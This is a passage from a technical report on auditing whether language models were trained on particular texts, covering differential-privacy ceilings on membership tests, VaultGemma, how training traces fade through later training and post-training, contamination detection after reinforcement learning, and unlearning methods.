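When a single update includes all $k$ records, they shift the sum of the clipped gradients by a vector $v = \tilde g_1 + \dots + \tilde g_k$, while the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every direction. The best test measures the update along $v$, where the means with and without the records are $\lVert v\rVert/(\sigma C)$ standard deviations apart.

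One record can produce a shift of length at most $C$. If the gradients of $k$ records all have length $C$ and point in the same direction, the shift has length $kC$, and the separation is $k$ times as large as for one record. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, uses the same reasoning to bound the effect of a group. If the gradients still have length $C$ but are at right angles to each other, the shift has length $\sqrt{C^2 + \dots + C^2} = \sqrt k\,C$ by Pythagoras' theorem.

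The same scaling applies to the whole run. In the worst case the guarantee for $k$ records weakens to $k\mu$, a linear rule that *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) also gives. In the orthogonal case the separation grows to $\sqrt k\,\mu$. For $\mu = 0.3$, this calculation gives the following ceilings:

| Records tested together | Highest AUC, orthogonal gradients | Highest AUC, aligned gradients |
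|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.983 |
| 100 | 0.983 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

A guarantee that makes one document practically undetectable therefore does not rule out an almost perfect test on a hundred documents. Under the ceiling, a test needs at least 69 records in the orthogonal case and nine in the aligned case to reach 80% power at the 5% significance level.

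Articles from one newspaper probably fall between the two cases, because they share a style and subjects but differ in content. Near-duplicates are close to the aligned case. If real gradients are shorter than $C$ or partly cancel each other, the separation is smaller than in either column.

These ceilings apply to an observer who sees every noisy update. An auditor sees only the final model, and often only its token probabilities, so a test may find much less leakage than the ceilings allow. For a simple linear loss function, *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) reports $\varepsilon = 0.806$ when accounting for every step and $\varepsilon = 0.291$ for the final model alone. The same paper notes that for losses in general, the step-by-step figure can be exact even when the developer releases only the final model. An auditor therefore can't assume a lower ceiling for a language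 model and has to measure the actual leakage.

The guarantee limits only the effect of training on the records, not the bias $b$ from an unfair comparison. That bias can cause false alarms as easily on a privately trained model as on any other.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model from Google, is the largest test of private pretraining described in detail so far. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. The privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ with $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

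The privacy guarantee's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers packed short documents together and split long ones to fill these sequences. They also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. If repeated sampling produced two identical sequences, the guarantee treats them as separate units.

A document of 10,000 tokens would therefore fill about ten units, or about 70 if the developers sampled it seven times. Ganesh quotes a general lemma that converts an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee for one unit into a $(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$ guarantee for $k$ units. With VaultGemma's figures and $k = 10$, this gives $\varepsilon = 20$ and $\delta = 0.53$, which guarantees almost nothing. From 11 units on, $\delta$ exceeds 1 and the lemma gives no guarantee at all. Ganesh says the lemma is unlikely to be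 tight for DP-SGD, so the real protection for groups of units is probably better.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of $\mu$. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined guarantee of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one. For $T$ steps with randomly drawn batches, the usual approximation is

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)}$$

VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch. If the 13 trillion tokens make up about 12.7 billion sequences, then $q$ is about 0.00004, $\mu$ is about 0.05, and the AUC for one sequence can be at most 0.51. This limit is much stricter than $\varepsilon = 2$ suggests, because when $\delta$ is so small, $\varepsilon$ mostly describes extremely rare outcomes.

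On this estimate, even an observer of every update would need at least 2,800 sequences for 80% power if the sequences' gradients were orthogonal. That is nearly three million tokens, or roughly 20 novels, so a single novelist would have little chance of detecting use, but the guarantee does not rule out detecting the use of a large newspaper archive. If the gradients were fully aligned, about 54 sequences could be enough. An auditor with only the final model would probably need more text.

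Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy showed some. This is good evidence that VaultGemma rarely reproduces its training data. They did not report a membership test, however, and their result is weak evidence about pooled tests, which can detect shifts in probability far too small to make a model reproduce 50 tokens.

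### What private fine-tuning leaves to detect

There are more experiments on fine-tuning, where non-private training leaves strong traces. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 test records, each containing an email address or phone number. They repeated these records between one and 50 times and kept 1,000 similar records out of training. The table compares training without privacy, with clipping alone, and with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$. Its last two columns give accuracy on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

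| Model | AUC, no privacy | AUC, clipping only | AUC, DP-SGD | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.631 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.738 | 0.706 | 0.497 | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.514 | 0.528 | 0.492 | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.697 | 0.661 | 0.470 | 54% | 32% |

DP-SGD removed the usual signal for single records. In tests that tried to extract the private values, Gemma-2 trained without differential privacy revealed 88% of the values it had seen ten times. With DP-SGD, none of 9,600 attempts across the four models succeeded, even for values repeated 50 times. In a wider comparison with $\varepsilon$ set to 3, 5 and 8, the AUC stayed close to 0.5.

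At $\varepsilon = 5$, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection for a record that appears 50 times, but the measured protection was far stronger. That protection depended on noise, since with clipping alone LLaMA leaked every value that appeared 50 times in its training data.

A pooled test might still detect the training, but the LLaMA result shows how it could mislead. With 800 members and 1,000 non-members, an AUC of 0.453 is about 3.5 standard errors below chance, and the AUC barely changed over three training runs. Training on a record should not lower its membership score, so the two groups of records probably differed slightly from the start. Dataset inference can use a score in either direction, so it could correctly report training here because of that initial difference rather than any effect of the training.

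VaultGemma's results also show why anyone who claims that a model was trained privately must specify which stage the claim covers. Private pretraining did not protect data that the researchers added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 46% of the values repeated 50 times during that stage.

Results were similar for larger models. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b on 5,000 artificial medical records and 100 test records that each contained an invented drug name. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$, the models predicted the invented names poorly even when a record had occurred 64 times in the training data. Rewriting the records with instructions to replace distinctive details gave a better balance of privacy and capability, but no formal privacy guarantee.

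DP-SGD's effect in this experiment may come partly from making fewer updates to the model. All methods went through the data twice, but ordinary fine-tuning used batches of four records and DP-SGD used batches of about 512, which works out to about 3,670 updates for ordinary fine-tuning and 29 for DP-SGD. A non-private run with 29 updates would show how much of the protection, and of the lost capability, came from the privacy mechanism. Noor and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same batch size and number of passes in all three conditions.

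### Tests for a user's data

Neither experiment pooled evidence from many documents to decide whether a collection was used. No published study seems to have applied dataset inference to a language model trained with differential privacy, at the scale of a pretraining corpus or in fine-tuning. The closest experiment concerns user inference, which tests whether a developer trained on any texts from a particular person or source.

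Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, give the auditor $m$ new texts by the user, which need not have been in the training data. The score averages how much more probable these texts are under the fine-tuned model than under a reference model:

$$\hat T = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

A test for whether a model was trained on a user's texts can use other texts by the same user if the training made those easier to predict. Researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model on emails from half of a group of 136 Enron employees. They then tried to distinguish these employees from the rest using emails that were not in the training data.

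| Training | AUC for users | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 0.881 | 2.43 |
| DP-SGD variant, $\varepsilon = 32$ | 0.679 | 2.67 |
| DP-SGD variant, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 0.667 | 2.71 |
| DP-SGD variant, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 0.647 | 2.77 |

The unit of privacy was one email, but the median employee in the dataset had 279. As the theory leads one to expect, the evidence was much weaker than before but still present. With about 68 employees in each group, an AUC of 0.647 is roughly three standard errors above chance. A chance difference between the two groups could still explain part of that excess, especially since the AUC hardly changed between $\varepsilon = 32$ and $\varepsilon = 2$.

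Under the normal model, a test that pooled whole users would need five users in each group without differential privacy and about 44 at $\varepsilon = 2$. A publisher with several hundred authors could in principle reach the larger number, but each author would need enough text in the training data. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning on a small set of emails.

Kandpal and colleagues also report that the share of users detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 4.4% to between 8.8% and 10.3% with differential privacy. With 68 users, this is a rise from three people to six or seven, too few to support any conclusion.

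The non-private test was also run on news articles, with each web domain treated as a user. The AUC was 0.62 when the auditor had one article from a domain and 0.68 with 50. If the articles were independent, 50 of them should have raised the AUC to 0.98. Articles from one site share a style and subjects that make them easier or harder to predict as a group, and averaging more of them does not remove this difference between sites.

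The same effect could weaken dataset inference that uses unpublished drafts as the held-out set, even when the drafts share no passages with the published chapters.

### The cost to the developer

Private training takes a lot of computation because the noise has to be small compared with the sum of many gradients, which requires very large batches. VaultGemma's developers used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, each of which processed 64 rounds of four sequences per update. They shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such batches feasible. At about 518,000 sequences per update, the run processed some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data.

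The resulting model was still much weaker than its non-private counterpart. Sinha and colleagues compare it with Gemma 3 1B and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

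VaultGemma's developers describe its quality as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy does not account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in factual accuracy. On questions about artificial intelligence, the average factuality score was 43% for VaultGemma, 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2.

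Differential privacy also makes fine-tuning slower and less effective. In the Enron experiment, a private run took 24 hours instead of 1.5. Even at $\varepsilon = 32$, its final loss was higher than the loss ordinary training reached after a third of one pass through the data. Few developers of commercial models would accept these drawbacks merely to weaken an audit, but a hospital fine-tuning a model on patient records might accept them to protect patients' privacy.

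### What a developer would have to disclose

A statement that a developer used differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$ tells an auditor very little. To work out what a pooled test could find, the auditor needs to know:

- what the privacy unit was, how the developer split documents into units, and how it counted repeated copies;
- whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing or replacing a unit;
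- the noise multiplier, the sampling method, the sampling probability and the number of steps, from which the auditor can recompute the full guarantee instead of relying on one pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$;
- which training stages the guarantee covers, and whether the developer also used the text outside them.

Sinha and colleagues disclose most of this. They also say that the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, was not built with differential privacy. The tokenizer probably reveals very little about any one collection, but the privacy guarantee for the training run does not cover it.

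Private training code can contain errors even when its settings are correct. The documentation of *JAX-Privacy* (2026), the library used to train VaultGemma, warns that all parts of a private training program must fit together closely. Existing training software often keeps them separate, which makes errors easy to introduce and hard for an auditor to find. For example, if the program draws batches differently than the accounting assumes, the published $\varepsilon$ may be too low.

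A membership test can disprove a claimed privacy guarantee but cannot confirm it. With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could flip a coin for each of many test records to decide whether it enters the training data. If the test's AUC then clearly exceeded the ceiling for the claimed $\mu$, either the code or the privacy accounting would be wrong. A lower AUC would be consistent with the claim, but it could also occur if the protection were weaker than claimed and the test were too poor to detect this.

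A developer that reports training with differential privacy may still have trained on every document in a collection, because differential privacy only limits how much each unit of data can change the model. When the unit is a short sequence, a positive result for thousands of documents is consistent with the guarantee, and a negative result is weak evidence that the developer left them out.

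## Further training after the corpus has been seen

A differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, but every further update can weaken the traces that ordinary training leaves, which auditors look for as evidence. Most developers keep training a model long after it has processed a given text, first on the rest of the pretraining data and then on instructions, preferences and reinforcement learning tasks.

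### How later updates overwrite a trace

Training on a text moves the model's parameters slightly in a direction that makes the text more probable. Later training on other texts moves the same parameters again, and some of these changes happen to cancel part of the earlier one.

How much survives depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which developers usually lower as training proceeds. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, treat the finished model as a weighted sum of all its updates. With AdamW, the dominant training algorithm for language models, the weight of update $i$ out of $T$ is

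$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that update and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. A high learning rate at that update increases the weight, and every later step reduces it a little.

To see what finished models retain, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and then computed the final loss on each training batch in its original order. On early batches the models did about as well as on text they had never trained on, even where the formula gave those batches a sizeable weight. The explanation they offer is that each update suits the parameters as they are at that moment, and it loses its effect once other updates have moved them elsewhere. They therefore add a second factor and predict the shape of the curve as

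$$\hat L(t) = 1 - c(t)^p\, t^m$$

where $t$ is the fraction of training completed when the model reached the batch, $p$ and $m$ are fitted constants, and a value of 1 means no visible trace.

Text seen earlier in training can leave a clearer trace than the most recent text. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its maximum after 70% of training. The finished model had its lowest loss on batches from before the drop, and a higher loss on the batches it had trained on last. Traces also became fainter as the amount of training text per parameter grew. This makes auditing harder, since developers now train even small models on thousands of tokens per parameter.

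### Forgetting in the OLMo 2 experiment

Banaei and colleagues could follow this process document by document because they knew when each inserted text appeared in training. They saved a checkpoint of the treated model every 1,000 updates, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and compared each one with the counterfactual model's checkpoint from the same step.

Before a document was inserted, the average difference within pairs stayed within 0.0011 nats per token of zero. It jumped at the insertion and then decayed, falling to 68% of its peak after another 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Both models trained on the same data after the insertion, so the decay is not due to the counterfactual model catching up.

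The table compares documents from the start and the end of the stage. Its last column is the product of the two before it.

| Position in the stage | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The early documents had a much larger initial effect because the learning rate was still high, but most of that effect then faded. The late documents had a small initial effect, which had little time to fade. Over the first 90% of the stage, the final effect even rose slightly with later placement, so anyone who had only the finished model would have concluded that a single exposure is never forgotten.

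The early documents lost 79% of their effect, and weight decay explains little of this. With the settings used here, it would shrink the earliest updates by less than 10% by the end of the stage. Updates on other text must have caused most of the loss, which agrees with the second factor in Bergsma and colleagues' formula.

The shares in the table are upper limits because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after an insertion, so the true peaks were higher and the surviving shares lower. The near-perfect balance between early and late documents depends on this schedule, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. Under a constant rate, early documents would start with no advantage, and their effect would still have longer to fade.

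Nobody has traced a document in this way through trillions of tokens of pretraining. If only a third of a collection still showed an effect at the end of pretraining, a pooled test would need nine times as many documents, just as it would if the developer had trained on only that third.

### What post-training left

Banaei and colleagues then put the treated model and the counterfactual through the full official post-training recipe. This consisted of two passes of instruction tuning over 862,000 example conversations, preference tuning on 372,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and then two stages of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

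The percentages in the table compare each stage with the end of mid-training, not with the stage before it. The figure of 13 pairs comes from the paper, and the other pair counts come from applying the same formula, $2.487^2/d^2$, to the effect sizes.

| After | Average effect | Share of mid-training effect | Effect size $d$ | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
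| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.731 | 3.7% | 15 |
| Preference tuning | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.708 | 4.8% | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.55 | 0.697 | 4.7% | 21 |

The raw effect recovered during preference tuning, but the standard deviation of the differences grew faster, from 0.0239 to 0.0343, so the evidence per pair still declined. Even so, a test that needs 13 pairs on the base model needs only 21 on the finished assistant.

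These traces probably persisted largely because the later updates were small. Instruction tuning started at 40% of mid-training's learning rate, preference tuning started at about a thirtieth, and reinforcement learning used less than a hundredth. The traces may also have lasted because they had already been through part of mid-training, which removed the parts that fade fastest.

The average effect persisted better than the ranking of individual documents did. The correlation across pairs between the effects at mid-training and those at the end of reinforcement learning was only 0.32. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while for full arXiv papers it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. An auditor who uses a base model to pick the most revealing documents therefore can't expect the same ones to be the most revealing in the assistant built from it.

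The 21 pairs are a best case, because the counterfactual had gone through identical post-training. An auditor who compares an assistant with an untuned reference also measures everything that post-training changed, which would add noise and possibly bias. The researchers also scored the documents as plain text, whereas many commercial models can only be used in a chat format.

### Why results for benchmark questions can look worse

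Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that detectors were much less reliable at identifying benchmark questions learned in fine-tuning once the model had also gone through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing in the OLMo 2 result, but several differences could explain the apparent contradiction.

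The documents inserted into OLMo 2's mid-training data were papers, encyclopaedia pages and forum posts. Its later reinforcement learning covered mathematics and instruction following, so it probably changed the model's predictions for such texts very little. When a model is first trained on benchmark questions during fine-tuning and then on similar problems, the later training is directly relevant to both the questions it has seen and those it hasn't, and could narrow the gap between them.

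The two kinds of test also score different text. Banaei and colleagues scored the exact tokens the model had trained on. Developers seldom publish the worked solutions they use to train reasoning models, so an auditor often has to score the model's own answers instead.

The OLMo 2 figures also depend on an almost ideal reference model. Most scores for benchmark questions use no reference model, and on OLMo 2 such scores performed near chance even before post-training.

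Small benchmarks make detection even harder. With 15 questions used in training and 15 left out, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.11, so a true AUC of 0.60 is indistinguishable from guessing. The standard error would be 0.006 with the 4,832 pairs of the OLMo 2 experiment.

Studies of benchmark questions usually score single items, and the OLMo 2 result after post-training also looks like a failure when scored that way. Nobody seems to have run a matched-pair test on questions learned in fine-tuning, before and after reinforcement learning, so the figure of 21 pairs cannot be applied directly to benchmarks.

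A comparison across training stages supports the view that the type of text matters. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 detection methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. A classifier using only the words of the texts did no better than chance at telling them apart. The zlib ratio was the best method that needed no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.59 for pretraining data, 0.78 for mid-training data and 0.67 for post-training data.

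These figures do not show that traces of post-training data fade or that traces of mid-training data last. Shi, Xiang and colleagues attribute the peak to curated mathematics such as GSM8K, which was far easier to detect than other material. Part of that difference may not be due to membership, because they did not match the texts on difficulty. When Banaei and colleagues did, the zlib ratio's AUC on mid-training documents was only 0.517. The two studies also used different documents, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap between their results.

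Reinforcement learning can also make data that a model memorised earlier easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) tested this on three models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, using factual questions that contained no personal data. After the training, it was easier to extract email addresses from the Enron collection that the models had memorised long before. The models did not produce invented addresses that had never been in the training data, so they were recalling addresses rather than guessing them. The experiment covers one kind of data and measures extraction, not membership scores, but its results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning erases earlier traces.

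### Questions used in reinforcement learning itself

A developer may also use the disputed material as reinforcement learning tasks. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and the update makes the rewarded answers more probable. This does not train the model to predict the wording of the question or a published solution, so loss and Min-K% provide little evidence that the material was used.

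*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2-7B, using questions from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The reinforcement learning runs included 64 of these questions among their 640 training prompts and excluded another 64. Signs of membership were far stronger after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for a different trace. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model to one rewarded line of reasoning. If the model has practised a question, they argue, it will have trouble leaving that line even on request. Their method, Self-Critique, tests this in three steps:

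1. The auditor asks the question and has the model choose the most probable token at every position. For each position the auditor records the entropy, $H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible.
2. The auditor repeats the question, includes the first answer, asks for a different solution and records the entropies again.
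3. The auditor compares the two sequences, $E_1$ and $E_2$. A high similarity counts as evidence that the developer used the question.

The score is the cosine similarity of the sequences, with zeros added to the shorter one, multiplied by a penalty for unequal length:

$$S = \frac{E_1\cdot E_2}{\lVert E_1\rVert\,\lVert E_2\rVert}\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

If the answers have 400 and 500 tokens, for example, the penalty multiplies the similarity by 0.8.

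To test the method, Tao and colleagues added half of the questions from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a large set of reinforcement learning problems. They also used two kinds of artificial logic puzzle that could not have been in the pretraining data. The table shows the average AUC over the four sets. Recall, one of the older methods, places unrelated text before a problem and measures how much the problem's log-probability changes.

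| Score | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recall | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On a smaller Qwen model and one type of puzzle, Self-Critique reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.61 across three reinforcement learning algorithms. It also needs little access to the model's token probabilities. On the 2025 competition, its AUC was 0.70 when the auditor had the probabilities of only the three most likely tokens at each position, and 0.72 with the top 50.

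The results are promising but uncertain. Each competition had only 30 questions, 15 of them in training, so an AUC of 0.72 is two standard errors above chance. The consistency across two models and four sets of questions is better evidence than any one AUC.

Tao and colleagues did not pool their scores. Under the normal model, 80% power would require 23 questions in each set at an AUC of 0.70 and 49 at 0.64. If the developer had used a full AIME year, its 30 questions would be enough at 0.70 but not at 0.64, and the auditor would also need about as many comparable unused questions. The two sets would have to be similar in difficulty too, because a question with only one natural solution may produce two similar answers whether or not the model was trained on it.

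Familiarity from pretraining causes a similar problem. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues used half of the GSM8K test questions for reinforcement learning on a model whose pretraining data had probably contained many of them. Self-Critique worked much better on the questions that showed the least sign of earlier exposure. Testing random subsets of the same size brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from having fewer questions. An auditor should therefore expect weaker results on old, widely copied benchmarks and report separately on the questions that look least familiar.

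### Which data resists forgetting

Repetition seems to help detection after post-training. When Banaei and colleagues included papers inserted several times and pages the model already knew, the overall effect size rose from 0.45 to 0.50 after post-training, and the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 7.3% to 9.1%. They attribute the rise to the documents with several copies, whose scores varied less after post-training while their large effects mostly remained.

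A model may also retain more of a corpus through later fine-tuning if it sees the corpus in several stages of training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on web text, trained it on texts about music and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. In some runs they also mixed part of the music data into pretraining. Right after the music stage, all versions had nearly the same loss on music, but after the chemistry stage, the versions that had seen music data in pretraining retained more of what they had learned about music.

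This held even when every version trained on the music data exactly once in total and only the division of that data between stages differed. The pattern was the same for other combinations of data and for a model with a billion parameters.

The finding is ambiguous for an auditor. Feng and colleagues measured the loss on music texts held out of training, so they showed that knowledge of the subject survived. That knowledge makes texts about music easier to predict, whether or not they were used in training. The spillover that biases an unfair comparison could therefore persist even if no evidence remains that the developer used particular documents.

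The OLMo 2 data is a more direct check, with less encouraging results. The model had already seen some Wikipedia pages in both training stages. One more exposure to an edited version of such a page was easy to detect at first, with an AUC of 0.950. After post-training, the AUC was 0.739, about the same as for pages that had been new to the model, so having seen a page before did not help keep the extra exposure detectable. The experiment could not show how post-training affected traces of the earlier exposures, because the counterfactual had them as well.

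Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of post-training and wrongly after it, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with higher rates for culture and general knowledge, and it usually decreased with model size. But a model can answer correctly without retaining a detectable trace of a particular text, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model no longer responds well to that form of question. The result makes wholesale erasure by ordinary post-training unlikely, but it is little help in estimating how many documents a membership test would need.

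### What earlier checkpoints give an auditor

An earlier checkpoint of the same model is a ready-made reference, and developers of open models often publish at least the version from before post-training. The auditor can measure how far the loss fell between the two versions, and compare the fall for the suspect texts with the fall for the held-out texts:

$$\Delta = \left(L^{\text{early}}_{\text{suspect}} - L^{\text{late}}_{\text{suspect}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{early}}_{\text{held-out}} - L^{\text{late}}_{\text{held-out}}\right)$$

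If the loss falls from 2.80 to 2.70 on the suspect texts and from 2.90 to 2.83 on the held-out ones, $\Delta$ is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. The suspect texts were easier from the start, but that constant difference cancels. Spillover still affects $\Delta$ if the developer trained on more material resembling one set than the other.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test needed about 2,700 documents in each set when it used the loss alone, but only 87 matched pairs when it compared the model with its checkpoint from before mid-training. Combining this comparison with Min-K% raised the AUC from 0.603 to 0.626, which under the normal model reduces the number of documents needed by about another third.

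A series of checkpoints can also show when the developer used a collection, which may matter if a licence had expired or a lawsuit had begun. If the suspect texts show a sudden gain that the held-out texts do not share, and the gain then gradually declines, the pattern is hard to explain by a difference in difficulty between the two sets. For documents from the start of mid-training, the effect shortly after insertion was nearly five times as large as at the end, so an auditor with the right checkpoint could test a small collection. The pattern is clear only if the documents arrived close together. In a thoroughly shuffled corpus they are spread throughout the run, so the auditor would see the two sets diverge slowly at most.

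Access to the model from before post-training is particularly valuable for short texts. For StackExchange posts, the AUC falls from 0.962 before post-training to 0.745 afterward. If scores are normally distributed, this raises the number of documents needed in each set from about two to about 15.

The most useful checkpoint for testing whether a task was used in reinforcement learning is the one from just before that stage. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares that checkpoint with the finished model, measuring how much more often the finished model solves a given task and how much its answers have changed. The paper reports that these measurements can still detect whether a task was used, although methods that look for memorised text miss it. Reinforcement learning also improves performance on tasks it never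 included, so the auditor again needs comparable unused tasks to judge how large an improvement is suspicious.

An earlier checkpoint can help only if the developer made it before using the collection. If the same articles were already in the pretraining data, subtracting the checkpoint's scores removes most of the evidence of that first use, and the test detects only what later exposures added. A negative result then does not rule out that the developer used the collection earlier.

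## Unlearning the corpus after training

In unlearning, a developer deliberately tries to remove the traces of a corpus, which ordinary later training weakens only as a side effect. Developers usually do this because someone has asked them to delete personal data or a rights holder has complained. A developer that announces unlearning has usually admitted to training on the texts, so the auditor only has to check the removal. If the developer has announced nothing, the auditor needs to know whether a pooled test could still detect the original use.

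The forget set is the texts to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Exact unlearning means training the model again from the start on the retain set alone. The new model contains no information about the forget set except what other texts reveal, such as reprints and quotations. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as taking too much computation for large language models, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead, which takes much less computation, and aims to make it behave like the retrained model.

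### What approximate methods aim for

Many approximate methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write as

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The second term keeps the model useful on other texts, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the objective has no stopping point, and continued training can leave the model unable to write coherent text.

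Negative preference optimization, or NPO, borrows from preference tuning and treats the forget set as a collection of bad answers. Let $r$ be the log-probability of a text under the changing model minus its log-probability under the original model. The term for that text is

$$\ell(r) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dr} = 2\sigma(\beta r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a positive constant. At the start $r$ is 0 and the derivative is 1, so NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. As the text becomes less probable than before, $r$ turns negative and the push fades towards zero.

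A third family of methods changes internal representations. The best-known, RMU, pushes a middle layer's activations on a forget text towards a fixed random vector, so later layers receive little meaningful information about the text.

All three objectives push the model away from its earlier behaviour. The developer doesn't have the retrained model, so none of the objectives can use its behaviour as a target, and a method can easily stop too early or go too far.

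### Too little and too much unlearning

Successful unlearning gives the forget set the same scores as a retrained model would. If the held-out set is fair, the forget set and the held-out set then have the same average score. Suppose held-out texts have an average membership score of −2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.50, and the auditor has 200 texts in each set. The table shows the results the auditor would expect in four invented cases.

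| Model | Average score, forget set | AUC | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −2.25 | 0.64 | 5.0 |
| Too little unlearning | −2.35 | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| Retrained | −2.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Too much unlearning | −2.65 | 0.42 | −3.0 |

A one-sided test gives the same result for the over-unlearned model as for the retrained one. A two-sided test at the 5% level is positive when $t$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so it detects both incomplete and excessive unlearning. It needs about 27% more documents than the one-sided test for the same power.

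An auditor who tests a single score, such as the loss, has to use a two-sided test. Dataset inference does not need one, because its fitted weights can use a score in either direction. In either case, an unusually low score could come from a mismatch between the two sets rather than from unlearning, so the auditor should repeat the test on an unrelated model.

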